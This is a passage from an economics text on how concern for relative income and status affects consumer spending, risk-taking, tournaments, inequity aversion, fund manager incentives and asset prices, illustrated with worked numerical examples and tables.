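In a second society, more people have middle incomes: 10% earn between $20,000 and $40,000, 40% between $40,000 and $60,000, 40% between $60,000 and $80,000, and 10% more than $80,000. Average income is $60,000 in both societies. The table gives visible spending and utility, with money in thousands of dollars.

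| Income | Spending, incomes spread evenly | Spending, incomes bunched | Utility, incomes spread evenly | Utility, incomes bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 35 | 40 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 46 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 80 | 50 | 56.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

When incomes are close together, a person can overtake many others by spending a little more, so competition is fiercer. A person with $50,000 also has fewer people below them in the more equal society. In Hopkins and Kornienko's full model, too, people with low incomes spend more on the visible good in a more equal society and are worse off.

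That result holds income fixed, but making a society more equal usually raises low incomes. The person one tenth of the way up the distribution has $28,000 in the first society and $40,000 in the second, and their utility rises from 0.4 to 1.0. Hopkins and Kornienko (2010), in *Which Inequality?*, point out the seemingly opposite results that greater equality lowers utility at a given low income and raises it at a given low rank. Saying without qualification that equality harms the poor in this game is therefore misleading, because the people it harms are further up the distribution. The person three tenths of the way up gains $6,000 and keeps the same rank, but their utility falls from 3.6 to 3.0. *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* (2009) shows that a person's utility can fall even when both their income and their rank rise.

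The 2010 paper also separates inequality of incomes from inequality of the rewards that rank brings, such as university places, jobs or spouses. People who want those rewards behave as if they cared about rank itself. In the society with evenly spread incomes, if the reward runs from 0.25 at the bottom to 0.75 at the top, instead of from 0 to 1, a higher rank brings a smaller gain. The consumer with $60,000 then spends $20,000 on the visible good instead of $40,000, and utility rises at every income. Hopkins and Kornienko find that more equal rewards benefit most people and, under some conditions, everyone.

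### Rank, the average and the people above

In *Cardinal Sins?*, people care about distances instead of rank. Their status is

−αD − βA

where D is how far others are ahead of them, averaged over the whole population, and A is how far they are ahead of others, averaged in the same way. The weight α measures how much they mind being behind. A positive β means that they also mind being ahead, and a negative β means that they enjoy it. When β = −α, status equals α times the gap between their own spending and the average, so comparison with the mean is a special case. With the utility function that Hopkins uses for most examples, it corresponds to a comparison weight of λ = α/(1 + α).

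The next table shows visible spending by a person with $60,000. In the last column, incomes are spread evenly except that the richest quarter's run up to $140,000, which raises the average to $65,000. The rows for comparison with the average and with the people above use Hopkins's function with α = 1. Only the changes along each row matter, because the rank row uses a different utility function.

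| What people compare | Incomes spread evenly | Incomes bunched | Richest quarter richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | $40,000 | $46,000 | $40,000 |
| Distance from the average | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,800 |
| Distance from those above only | $37,400 | $36,800 | $38,400 |

When people compare themselves by rank, their spending depends only on the incomes of poorer people, so a rise in top incomes doesn't affect those below. When they compare themselves with the average, a change in inequality affects people at a given income only if it changes the average. People who compare themselves only with those richer than them respond both to higher top incomes and to changes in inequality that leave the average the same. Hopkins proves that, for them, greater inequality with the same average income lowers utility at most income levels and possibly at all, although the poor may spend either more or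 less. If only the top incomes grow, everyone spends more and all but the very richest are worse off.

Hopkins cites studies in which higher spending by the rich led people with lower incomes to spend more, which contradicts a pure rank model. These studies do not prove that people dislike being behind, since people may also learn what is worth buying by watching others.

The remedies also differ. When people compare themselves only with those who are richer, the richest person's visible spending harms others, but the richest person has nobody to envy. A planner who maximises total utility would cut that spending and leave the richest person worse off, much as an upstream factory loses when it has to pay for polluting a river.

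### Gambling for a higher place

Rank can make a cautious person accept a fair bet. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed that an extra dollar becomes less valuable as wealth rises, then more valuable over a middle range, then less valuable again. They had no good reason for the middle range to sit where it did in the distribution of wealth. Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, a paper published in 1992, supplied one. In its simplest case, utility is u(w) + kF(w), where w is wealth, F(w) is rank and k is the weight on rank. Its second derivative is

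u″(w) + kf′(w)

where f is the density of wealth. Diminishing returns to wealth make u″ negative, but f′ is positive wherever the next level of wealth up is more crowded. If it is large enough, the sum is positive and the person wants to gamble.

For example, a person with $30,000 can bet $10,000 on a coin toss. Winning would move them ahead of the 20% of the population who have between $30,000 and $40,000, while losing would move them behind only the 5% who have between $20,000 and $30,000. With u(w) = ln w and k = 1, the bet lowers expected utility from wealth by 0.059 and raises expected utility from rank by 0.075, so the person accepts. When the density of wealth has a single peak, only people below the most common level of wealth can want such bets.

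An almost equal distribution cannot last in this model, because a small win would carry someone past nearly everybody. A distribution with fewer people at each higher level of wealth is stable if status doesn't become more valuable too quickly as people rise. Gamblers ignore the effect on the people they overtake, so bets that suit them can be bad for the group. Robson finds that correcting for this would tend to mean taxing fair bets by the poor and subsidizing those by the rich.

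*The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* (Becker, Murphy and Werning, 2003) assumes that status makes consumption more enjoyable, which gives people another reason to gamble before they compete. Status also has this effect in the first visible-spending example, where an income of $60,000 gives a utility of 10, but an even chance of $40,000 or $80,000 gives an average utility of 12.5. The average is higher because the winner has more money left and enjoys it more at a higher rank.

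In the models of Robson and of Becker and colleagues, gambling is more common in equal societies and tends to attract people with intermediate wealth. Hopkins (2012), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, shows that the poorest gamble instead if the lowest rank brings almost no reward, because even a slight improvement is then extremely valuable. This can happen even when the poorest have substantial wealth. More unequal rewards then lead to more gambling, so Hopkins's model better fits evidence that crime is higher in more unequal societies than the earlier models do.

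### Leading and trailing in a tournament

In a tournament with one prize, a player's current position determines whether risk helps. For example, suppose two fund managers care only about finishing first, and one leads by four percentage points with a year to go. Each chooses a portfolio with a standard deviation of either 3 or 8 points. All portfolios have the same average return, and the managers' returns are independent and normally distributed. The table gives the trailing manager's chance of finishing first.

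| Trailing manager's choice | Leader takes low risk | Leader takes high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 17% | 32% |
| High risk | 32% | 36% |

The trailing manager does better with high risk and the leader with low risk, whatever the other does. In equilibrium, the trailing manager therefore gambles and has a 32% chance of winning. The gamble would be worthwhile even if it lowered the average return by a percentage point, since the chance of winning would still be 28%. By contrast, an investor with exponential utility who values X − λX̄ puts the same amount of money at risk even when four points ahead or behind.

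The leader's caution depends on the two portfolios being independent. If both managers can choose only between cash and the same stock, the leader can protect the lead by copying the trailing manager, who wants to do the opposite. Being predictable would then give the other manager an advantage, so both choose at random. If the stock has a standard deviation of 8 points and returns the same as cash on average, each manager picks the stock half the time, and the trailing manager wins only 15% of the time. *Risk-Taking Tournaments* (2008) analyses the choice between a safe and a risky strategy for every possible degree of correlation.

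The usual pattern can also change when players choose effort as well as risk. In *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, Kräkel and Sliwka (2004) study players of unequal ability and find that both may take high risks or both may play safe. Risk affects how hard they work as well as who wins. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) describes an earlier result by Hvide in which two equal players both choose high risk, because luck then matters more and they can work less. Two players who each wrongly believe they are stronger may take less risk, since each thinks they have a lead to protect.

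### Disliking inequality in both directions

The formula of Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999, gives separate weights to being behind and being ahead. With n players, player i has the utility

X_i − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(X_j − X_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(X_i − X_j, 0)

where both sums run over the other players. The first sum counts only people who have more than player i, and the second only people who have less. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β and that β is not negative, so people dislike inequality in both directions but mind being behind at least as much. Pure envy is the case with α above zero and β = 0: an envious person minds being behind but would not give up a cent to reduce a lead. If β = −α, the formula becomes the additive comparison again, apart from a constant multiplier.

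A three-player public-goods game shows the difference. Each player has $10 and can put any part of it into a common fund, which pays every player 50 cents for each dollar it receives. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with $15. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with $20 and the others with $10 each.

- A selfish player keeps the money, since $20 is more than $15.
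- With an additive comparison at λ = 1/2, contributing scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 and keeping the money scores 20 − 5 = 15. The temptation grows from 5 to 7.5.
- With pure envy, contributing scores 15 and keeping the money scores 20, as for a selfish player, because the player who keeps the money is ahead.
- With β = 0.6, contributing scores 15 and keeping the money scores 20 − 6 = 14, so the player contributes.

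Full cooperation is an equilibrium whenever every player's β is at least 1/2. So is contributing nothing, because a lone contributor would lose money and fall behind. One selfish player can be enough to end cooperation. If one of the three keeps the money and another contributes, a third player with β = 0.6 does better by withholding. Withholding gives that player $15, level with the free rider and $10 ahead of the contributor, for a score of 15 − 3 = 12. Contributing gives only $10, and any dislike of being behind the free rider lowers the score further.

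When players can punish free riders, dislike of being behind can support cooperation instead of undermining it. Suppose each contributor can reduce the free rider's payoff by $3 for every dollar spent. If both contributors spend $2, all three players end up with $8. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, neither contributor wants to spend less. One who spent nothing would have $10 but would score 7.4 instead of 8, because the free rider would have $14 and the other contributor $8. A selfish player who expects this punishment contributes and gets $15. Fehr and Schmidt use this mechanism to explain why people in experiments cooperate when they can punish free riders at their own expense, and why cooperation otherwise tends to fail.

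Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave these preferences to groups of five software agents that learned by trial and error in two simple video games. Because the agents earned rewards at different times, they compared running totals of recent rewards. They could also fine one another. In one game, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean up a water supply. Dislike of being ahead increased cleaning if enough agents had it, while dislike of being behind did not help. In the other game, apples stopped growing back where agents picked them all. Dislike of being behind worked much better in this game, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined those who picked too many. Agents that valued only their own apples failed to cooperate in either game. Hughes and colleagues attribute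 part of the improvement to the timing of the penalty for inequality, which an agent received as soon as someone took too much, long before the apples ran out.

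## Fund managers, benchmarks and asset prices

Fund managers may care about how their returns compare with their rivals' even if they feel no envy, because fund companies usually charge a percentage of the assets they manage and clients move money to the funds that did best. In *Competition among Portfolio Managers and Asset Specialization*, Basak and Makarov (2013) cite evidence of such flows for mutual funds, hedge funds and fund families, as well as studies that point to career concerns as another motive.

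### How client money creates a comparison

Suppose a fund's investments grow by a factor X while its rivals' grow by X̄, and clients then multiply the fund's assets by (X/X̄)^α. The number α measures how strongly clients chase returns. The fund ends up with

X^(1+α)/X̄^α = (X/X̄^λ)^(1+α), where λ = α/(1 + α)

A manager who cares only about the size of the fund therefore makes a ratio comparison. At α = 1, a fund that returns 10% while its rivals break even attracts new money worth 10% of its assets, and λ is 1/2. Basak and Makarov note this equivalence for managers with power utility.

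Flows also magnify a manager's own gains and losses. With α = 1, a manager whose risk aversion γ is 3 acts like one with γ = 5 and λ = 1/2. If many such managers trade the stock from the earlier examples, which returns 5% a year more than cash with a standard deviation of 20%, the ratio formula gives a holding of 42% of assets. They would hold the same amount without flows, because they all earn the same return and no money moves between them. If each trades a separate stock and the stocks have a correlation of 0.5, holdings fall to 31%, because managers whose stocks do worse than the others' also lose clients.

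### Contracts that reward relative results

Many contracts make the comparison explicit. *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* (Evans, Gómez and colleagues, 2024) examined the bonus terms of 1,043 American stock funds from 2006 to 2012. The relative bonus depended only on a peer benchmark, such as an index of similar funds, in 21% of the funds, only on a market index, such as the S&P 500, in 29%, and on both in 50%. These terms do not show how much money depends on the comparison. *Are Mutual Fund Managers Paid for Investment Skill?* (Ibert, Kaniel and colleagues) found that Swedish fund managers' pay responded surprisingly weakly to performance.

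In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström gave the standard reason for relative pay, which is that it filters out shared luck. Suppose two workers' luck has a correlation of 1/2 and each one's output has a standard deviation of $10,000. If a worker gets 60 cents for each dollar of output, pay has a standard deviation of $6,000. Subtracting 30 cents for each dollar of the colleague's output lowers this to about $5,200 and leaves the reward for effort unchanged.

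The same subtraction can add risk if the workers already compare their pay, as DeMarzo and Kaniel (2016) point out in *Relative Pay for Non-Relative Performance*, an early version of their work on peer networks. In their objective, which divides X − λX̄ by 1 − λ, the subtraction raises the standard deviation of each worker's relative pay from $10,400 to $13,700 at λ = 1/2. Part of the increase comes from a stronger incentive to work, but risk per unit of incentive also rises, by about 6%.

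An employer of both workers can avoid this by paying each 30 cents per dollar of their own output and ignoring the colleague's. Because the workers compare their pay, their relative pay at λ = 1/2 already falls with the colleague's output, and it depends on the two outputs exactly as pay does under the best contract for workers who make no comparison. DeMarzo and Kaniel prove that if the workers' attention to one another is symmetric, a single employer who commits to public contracts can always offset the comparison this way without losing output or profit. When λ is above 1/2 in this example, pay has to rise with the colleague's output. This may explain why many studies of chief executives find that their pay rises when other firms do well, although the theory of shared luck predicts the opposite.

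Separate employers do worse than a single employer because a firm that raises its worker's pay makes the other firm's worker feel poorer, but doesn't have to compensate that worker. In the example, each separate firm pays its worker 60 cents per dollar of output instead of 30. Each worker then feels a gain of $1.20 per extra dollar of output and works twice as hard as under a single employer. The extra pay for effort and risk uses up everything the firms gain by motivating their workers. DeMarzo and Kaniel call this a rat race and expect it to get worse when firms have to publish what they pay.

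### A fixed index and a peer average

With either kind of benchmark, a manager with exponential utility holds the Merton portfolio plus λ times the benchmark portfolio. If the Merton portfolio contains $50 million of stock, λ = 1/2 and the index portfolio contains $100 million, the manager holds $100 million. Managers paid relative to their peers' average also hold $100 million each, because 50/(1 − 1/2) = 100.

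The two groups respond differently to news. Suppose the stock's prospects improve and every manager's Merton portfolio grows to $60 million. Managers who follow the index increase their holdings to $110 million, since the index portfolio has not changed. Those who follow their peers are in a game with one another and increase theirs to $120 million, because each also has to match the others' purchases.

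Copying also requires knowing what the benchmark contains. An index's holdings are public, but a manager cannot see the private information on which rivals act today. Evans and colleagues show that copying therefore cannot remove all the risk in the peer average if some rivals use different information. A manager paid against peers can respond by doing more research, whereas one paid against a fixed index can adjust the portfolio until the relative bonus no longer affects effort. In the study's data, funds that paid managers against peers strayed further from their indices and earned more before fees. But fund companies choose their own contracts, and those that use peer benchmarks tend to have more demanding clients, so the contracts may not have caused the higher returns.

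### Two managers and a threshold

Clients often reward the best funds generously but react little to differences among poor ones. Basak and Makarov (2014), in *Strategic asset allocation in money management*, model this pattern as a game between two risk-averse managers. A manager whose return relative to the rival's passes a threshold receives new money, with larger leads bringing in more. A manager below the threshold receives none and invests as if there were no comparison.

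Suppose the two managers have equal returns shortly before the end of the year, and whoever finishes ahead will attract money. A stock will rise or fall by 10% with equal probability. If both managers hold half of their assets in it, they tie and neither attracts money. If one moves to 70% and the other to 30%, one will finish four percentage points ahead, and each is equally likely to win. The managers in the 2014 model also gamble in opposite directions when their results are close.

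A manager who is well ahead is sure to finish above the threshold, but a bigger lead still brings in more money. The leader then makes an ordinary ratio comparison, and moves towards the rival's portfolio if γ is above 1 (Basak and Makarov call this chasing) and away from it if γ is below 1. A manager who cares only about finishing first would have no reason to extend the lead.

In the example, either manager could take the bold side, so there are two equilibria. Basak and Makarov (2009), in *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management*, an earlier version of the paper, find several equilibria when the managers have similar risk aversion. When their risk aversion differs greatly, there is no equilibrium without randomising, because the managers cannot agree on who will miss out on new money in some market conditions. A high enough threshold weakens the competition and leaves a single equilibrium.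 Bhasin (2014), in *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management (Digest Summary)*, concludes that clients who want to know how their manager will trade should also study the competing managers.

Basak, Pavlova and Shapiro, in *Optimal Asset Allocation and Risk Shifting in Money Management*, find that a manager with no rivals gambles to finish ahead of a threshold set by a fixed benchmark, and may do so by making the portfolio either more or less volatile. With a peer benchmark, competitors' choices matter too. Roche and Sahuguet, in *Strategic Asset Allocation under Peer Group Benchmarks*, model managers who are paid a share of their lead over the benchmark and nothing if they fall short. They find that a more competitive benchmark leads managers to take more risk and choose strategies that differ more from one another.

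The 2013 model of Basak and Makarov has no threshold, gives each manager a different stock and always has exactly one equilibrium. In this model, greater risk aversion can make a manager take more risk if their stock offers little reward for its risk. Suppose the rival has logarithmic utility and a stock whose average extra return is 0.4 times its standard deviation. The rival's portfolio then has a volatility of 40%. The other manager's stock has an average extra return of only 0.1 times its standard deviation, and its correlation with the rival's stock is 0.8. At λ = 1/2, this manager chooses a volatility of 13% if their risk aversion is γ = 2, and 14.8% if it is γ = 5. The more cautious manager takes more risk because they use the stock mainly to keep pace with the rival.

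Basak and Makarov also find that two risk-tolerant managers may both gain from agreeing not to invest in each other's stock. They give up some diversification but compete less directly. Cautious managers usually prefer to trade both stocks.

### When everyone wants more of the same stock

In the models so far, managers can buy any amount of a stock without changing its price. But if the supply is fixed and all the investors in a market want more of the stock, its price rises until they no longer want more than is available.

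Let a share pay an uncertain amount at date T, with mean D and variance s², and let P be its price today. Cash pays no interest. An investor with exponential utility who subtracts λ_i times the average wealth wants

n_i = δ_i(D − P)/s² + λ_i n̄

shares, which is the earlier holdings formula written in shares instead of dollars. If there are S shares per investor, the average holding n̄ must equal S. Averaging the formula over all investors gives

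S = δ̄(D − P)/s² + λ̄S

and solving for the risk premium, the expected gain per share, gives

D − P = (1 − λ̄) × Ss²/δ̄

Comparison therefore multiplies the risk premium by 1 − λ̄. Suppose D = $105, s = $20, δ̄ = $4,000 and S = 50. Without comparison, the share costs $100 and has the same 5% return and 20% standard deviation as the stock in the earlier examples.

| Average weight λ̄ | Shares wanted per investor at $100 | Equilibrium price | Risk premium | Expected return |
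|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | $100.00 | $5.00 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 100 | $102.50 | $2.50 | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 500 | $104.50 | $0.50 | 0.5% |

The average investor owns 50 shares in every row, so a strong comparison affects the price but not the average holding, although the distribution of shares among investors can still change. At λ̄ = 0.5, an investor with average risk tolerance cuts its holding to 25 shares if it makes no comparison and holds 75 if its comparison weight is 1.

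When the price can adjust, an equilibrium also exists at λ̄ = 1, where there was none with a fixed positive premium. The price rises to $105, the premium disappears, and each investor is content to hold the average number of shares.

This calculation partly supports Espinosa and Touzi's remark that comparison encourages bubbles. Comparison raises the price, but never above the expected payment if the weights are between 0 and 1. In Galí's model, where consumers keep up with their neighbours, comparison likewise reduces investors' effective risk aversion by the factor 1 − λ.

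Some models fall between those where investors have no effect on prices and those where the supply of assets is fixed. In *Expected Utility Maximization for Competitive Agents*, Göll (2023) studies investors whose combined holdings influence stock prices. When this influence is linear, she finds exactly one equilibrium with constant holdings, under both exponential and power utility.

### The fear of being poorer than one's cohort

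In *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2008) model overlapping generations of people who care only about their own consumption. Members of the same cohort will later compete for the same investment opportunities. If the others in a cohort get rich, they bid up the price of those opportunities, and anyone whose wealth has not grown as much can afford less.

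Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone puts all their wealth into retirement assets, and that there is one asset per person, each paying $100,000. If everyone has $50,000, an asset costs $50,000. If everyone's wealth then doubles except one person's, the price doubles, so that person can buy only half an asset and has $50,000 to live on in retirement instead of $100,000. If everyone's wealth had doubled, nobody's retirement would have changed. A person with wealth X consumes $100,000 × X/X̄, where X̄ is average wealth. This is a ratio comparison with λ = 1, even though nobody cares how anyone else is doing.

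Housing can have the same effect. DeMarzo and Kremer told Rigoglioso (2007) that the cost of living in a community may depend on how wealthy its residents are. Suppose people spend 40% of their wealth on houses in fixed supply and the rest on goods whose prices do not change. If the others' wealth doubles, the price of housing doubles too, and a person whose wealth is unchanged can buy only half as much housing. Under the standard utility function for constant spending shares, utility depends on X/X̄^0.4. The comparison weight is the share spent on housing, and a person is hurt as much when the others' wealth doubles as by losing 24% of their own.

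If these people have a risk aversion of γ = 5, the ratio formula implies that they price stocks like investors with a risk aversion of 3.4, which reduces the reward for holding stock by about a third. Building more houses as people get richer would keep housing prices down and so weaken the comparison, but it would not weaken a comparison that came from envy.

In their full model, DeMarzo and colleagues find that investors herd into risky assets and drive down the expected return. The resulting bubble will probably burst and cause a substantial loss, but investors are afraid to bet against the crowd because they would be much poorer than the others if the risky asset succeeded. If the bubble burst, those who stayed out would avoid the loss at a time when the others were poorer and competed less for scarce goods.

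*Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, by DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, applies the idea to companies' spending on new technology. People may invest so much that the expected return becomes negative, because an asset that pays off when their competitors are rich and scarce goods are expensive works like insurance, and people accept an expected loss on insurance. In the premium formula above, a negative return would require an average weight above 1, so an extra dollar of average wealth would have to hurt a person more than losing a dollar of their own.

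Rigoglioso gives the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s as an example. Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, and by 2003 the value of the networks had fallen by more than 90% from its peak. The episode fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that investors overestimated the demand for cable. In the theory, investors know the odds and buy anyway. Price data from a boom and a crash don't show what investors believed, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

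### Herding on information

García and Strobl (2011), in *Relative Wealth Concerns and Complementarities in Information Acquisition*, find that when investors are sensitive to others' wealth, information can become more valuable to them as more people acquire it. These investors want to know what others know so that they can imitate their trades. In standard models of financial markets, information becomes less valuable as more people acquire it, because their trades reveal it through the price.

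To copy the peers' average portfolio, an investor must know what it contains. Suppose informed investors buy or sell short 50 shares each, depending on a weak private signal that the price does not reveal, and the value of a share has a standard deviation of $20. An uninformed investor with λ = 1/2 doesn't know whether the informed peers have bought or sold short. The resulting risk to the investor has a standard deviation of $100 if a fifth of the peers are informed and $500 if all of them are. With δ = $4,000, the investor would pay about $1.25 to remove the first risk and about $31 to remove the second, so the signal becomes more valuable as more peers have it.

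This reasoning applies to any signal the peers use. García and Strobl find that several equilibria can exist in which people herd on information. Investors could do a lot of research on one piece of news and little on another that is equally useful, only because they expect one another to follow the first.

### Trading risks with a rival

Comparison has a different effect when investors trade only with one another. If everyone buys the same stock, their wealth rises and falls together, but a contract between two investors widens the gap between them because one side's gain is the other's loss.

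*Equilibrium pricing under relative performance concerns* (Bielagk, Lionnet and Dos Reis, 2018) studies a derivative, a contract whose payment depends on a risk such as rainfall that nobody can trade directly. The agents also trade a stock whose price they cannot affect. Each agent adds its trading gains to its income, subtracts λ times the others' average trading gains, and minimises the risk of the result.

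Suppose a farm earns $1,000 more for each extra centimetre of rain, and a festival earns $1,000 less. A contract pays its buyer $1 for each centimetre above the average and costs the buyer the same for each centimetre below it. If neither compares itself with the other, the farm sells 1,000 contracts to the festival, and both are fully protected. If both have exponential utility, the same risk tolerance and the same λ, they trade only 1,000/(1 + λ) contracts, which is 667 at λ = 1/2 and 500 at λ = 1.

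At λ = 1, each side therefore keeps half of its weather risk. If it rains one centimetre more than usual, the festival loses $1,000 of income and gains $500 on the contracts, a net loss of $500. But the festival also counts the farm's $500 loss on the contracts as a gain, so the festival's relative result does not change and its measured risk is zero.

The price of the derivative falls if only the buyer makes the comparison and rises if only the seller does. Bielagk and colleagues also find that an agent's measured risk falls when its own λ rises and increases when the other agent's λ rises, so each would benefit from becoming more competitive. As both λs approach 1, trade in the derivative declines and stock holdings grow without limit until there is no equilibrium. The risk measures barely change, so a regulator who relied on each firm's own measure would get no warning.

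### Stocks inside and outside an index

Fixed indices can also move prices if enough managers follow them. In *Asset prices and institutional investors*, Basak and Pavlova (2013) study a market in which ordinary investors trade with institutions that care about their performance relative to an index. The institutions buy more of the stocks in the index, which raises their prices. Their trading also makes index stocks more volatile and more correlated with one another.

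If half of the investors in the earlier example are funds with λ = 1/2, and their index contains 50 shares of the stock per fund, each fund wants 25 more shares than an ordinary investor does. Average holdings must remain at 50, so ordinary investors hold 37.5 shares and funds hold 62.5, which requires a price of $101.25. A stock outside the index with the same risks and payments would still cost $100 if its returns were independent.

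If the funds compared themselves with one another instead, the price would be $101.67, because each fund would match half of the roughly 67 shares that each other fund holds rather than half of the 50 in the index. If the funds compared themselves with the average of all investors, the price would again be $101.25, because the supply fixes that average at 50. An index that represents the whole market can therefore affect prices exactly as a comparison with all investors does, even though only the comparison with all investors creates a game.

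Anil Kashyap, Natalia Kovrijnykh, Jian Li and Anna Pavlova showed in 2023 that when fund investors choose their managers' contracts, benchmarking inflates prices and crowds managers into the same trades. The higher prices make incentive contracts less effective at other funds, an effect that investors ignore when they choose a contract for their own manager.

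## Whether comparison makes investors worse off

Investors who judge themselves by their own wealth minus 90% of their peers' average each hold ten times their Merton portfolio when they all trade the same stock. By that measure, the comparison doesn't make them worse off. Frei and dos Reis proved that when investors with exponential utility can all trade the same assets at given prices, each reaches the same expected utility as without any comparison.

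Without comparison, an investor with δ = $4,000 holds $5,000 of the stock from the earlier examples and gains $250 a year on average, which is worth $125 after allowing for risk. At λ = 0.9, the investor holds $50,000 and gains $2,500 on average, and so do the peers. The relative gain is 2,500 − 0.9 × 2,500 = $250 and carries the same risk as before, so investing is still worth $125.

Frei and dos Reis assume that everyone starts with zero wealth. Without this assumption, λ times the peers' starting wealth would be subtracted from an investor's own. At λ = 1/2, an investor with $100,000 whose peers have $300,000 each would start at −$50,000. This initial shortfall makes the investor worse off, but the peers' trading cannot increase it.

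The equilibrium is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other set of portfolios would make one investor better off without making another worse off. This is because a solo investor could also have produced any relative result an investor gets, whatever the others hold, so no relative result is worth more than the best solo result. In equilibrium, all investors reach that maximum at once. Bäuerle and Göll likewise found that a planner who maximised a weighted sum of the investors' utilities would choose the same portfolios as the investors themselves.

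### Why consumers pay and investors do not

An investor can undo the effect of the peers' trades by copying λ times their average portfolio, which costs the same whatever the peers hold. If each peer buys another $10,000 of stock, an investor with λ = 1/2 moves $5,000 from cash into stock and gives up nothing else.

A household cannot do this. If its neighbours spend another $10,000 and λ = 1/2, it has to earn another $5,000 to keep its relative consumption unchanged, which takes 250 hours of work at $20 an hour. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) attributes the conflict between individual and social welfare to people comparing some things more than others. Households compare their cars more than their free time, so they give up too much free time for cars. The investors in these games care only about money, and they compare all of it. If fund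 managers could raise their returns by working at weekends, they would face the households' problem too.

### Four ways to break the result

Comparison can make investors worse off when they don't have equal access to the market. Suppose an employer bans one investor from trading the stock, while everyone else holds $10,000 of it at λ = 1/2. The peers gain $500 a year on average, which lowers this investor's relative result by $250. The swings in their wealth also expose the investor to a risk that is as bad as losing another $125. Comparison therefore adds $375 to the $125 a year that the ban would have cost without it. If λ were 0.9 for everyone, comparison would add $12,375. In an extreme example from Frei and dos Reis, the loss of utility is infinite.

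The result also fails when each stock has its own noise, because an investor who trades a separate stock cannot copy the peers without taking on shocks that they do not share. The investors' loss can be calculated from the equilibrium holdings and the expected utility formula in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*. The table does this for a large population of identical investors, each with a stock like the one above. It gives the yearly value of investing, measured by the investors' own relative standard, in equilibrium and if they all agreed to hold the amount that was best for the group.

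| Correlation between two stocks | λ = 0.5, equilibrium | λ = 0.5, agreement | λ = 0.9, equilibrium | λ = 0.9, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $31 | −$100 | $1 |
| 0.25 | $10 | $38 | −$124 | $2 |
| 0.5 | $28 | $50 | −$163 | $2 |
| 0.75 | $60 | $71 | −$228 | $5 |
| 1 | $125 | $125 | $125 | $125 |

A negative figure means everyone would be better off if nobody invested. At λ = 0.9 and a correlation of 0.75, investors hold about three times their Merton portfolios to keep pace with the common shocks, and so take three times the individual risk. They would all gain by cutting their holdings to 39% of the Merton amount, but none wants to do so alone. The equilibrium is Pareto optimal only in the bottom row.

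Letting more investors trade the same stock would bring a market closer to the bottom row. However, Du and colleagues point out that any one investor might then buy more of the stock to keep up or less to hedge the common risk.

The argument also depends on the investors' trades not affecting prices. In *Nash equilibria for relative investors with (non)linear price impact*, Bäuerle and Göll (2023) let the stock's average return rise or fall in proportion to the investors' average holding. An investor cannot undo this effect by copying the peers' portfolio, because the peers' trades change the return on everything the investor owns.

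Suppose that in a large population each $1,000 of average holding lowers the yearly return by a quarter of a percentage point. Without comparison, investors hold $4,000 each, the return is 4%, and investing is worth $80 a year. At λ = 1/2, they hold $6,667 each, the return falls to 3.3%, and investing is worth $56 a year. If their purchases instead raise the return by the same amount, comparison makes them better off. Without comparison, the return is 6.7% and investing is worth $222 a year. At λ = 1/2, the return is 10% and investing is worth $500 a year.

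In that second case, holdings grow without limit as the effect on returns approaches a critical strength, which is half a point per $1,000 in this example. Above that strength, the investors all sell the stock short and push its return below zero. Bäuerle and Göll show that if the effect grows more than proportionally with holdings, an investor can always gain by trading more, so no best response exists. Empirical work suggests that it grows less than proportionally. Each investor then has a best response if the others keep their holdings constant, although there may still be no equilibrium.

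Copying peers' holdings works only if the investor can keep the position, which limits on losses may prevent. An investor with $20,000 who holds $50,000 of stock loses everything if the stock falls by 40%. If the lender sells the stock at that point and the price then recovers, richer peers benefit but the investor does not. This danger does not appear under exponential utility, which allows wealth to fall below zero.

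*Relative portfolio optimization via a value at risk based constraint* (2025) studies two investors who must each keep up with a set fraction of the other's wealth, with at least a given probability. If the poorer investor starts with enough wealth, both can hold their usual portfolios, because these rise and fall in the same proportion. If the poorer investor starts too far behind, there may be no equilibrium.

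### Judging by absolute wealth

A fund's clients may not care how its rivals did, and a regulator may care only whether investors can bear their losses. Both would judge a portfolio by the investor's own wealth X rather than by X − λX̄.

When identical investors with exponential utility share one stock, each holds k = 1/(1 − λ) times the Merton portfolio δμ/σ². The average gain is then kδμ²/σ². The cost of risk is the variance divided by 2δ, or k²δμ²/(2σ²). Subtracting the second from the first gives the value of investing:

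(k − k²/2) × δμ²/σ²

Without comparison, k = 1 and the bracket equals 1/2. The share of the original value that remains at other weights is therefore 2k − k², which can also be written as

1 − (λ/(1 − λ))²

| λ | Stock held | Average yearly gain | Cost of risk | Value of investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $250 | $125 | $125 |
| 0.2 | $6,250 | $313 | $195 | $117 |
| 0.3 | $7,143 | $357 | $255 | $102 |
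| 0.4 | $8,333 | $417 | $347 | $69 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $12,500 | $625 | $781 | −$156 |
| 0.9 | $50,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 | −$10,000 |

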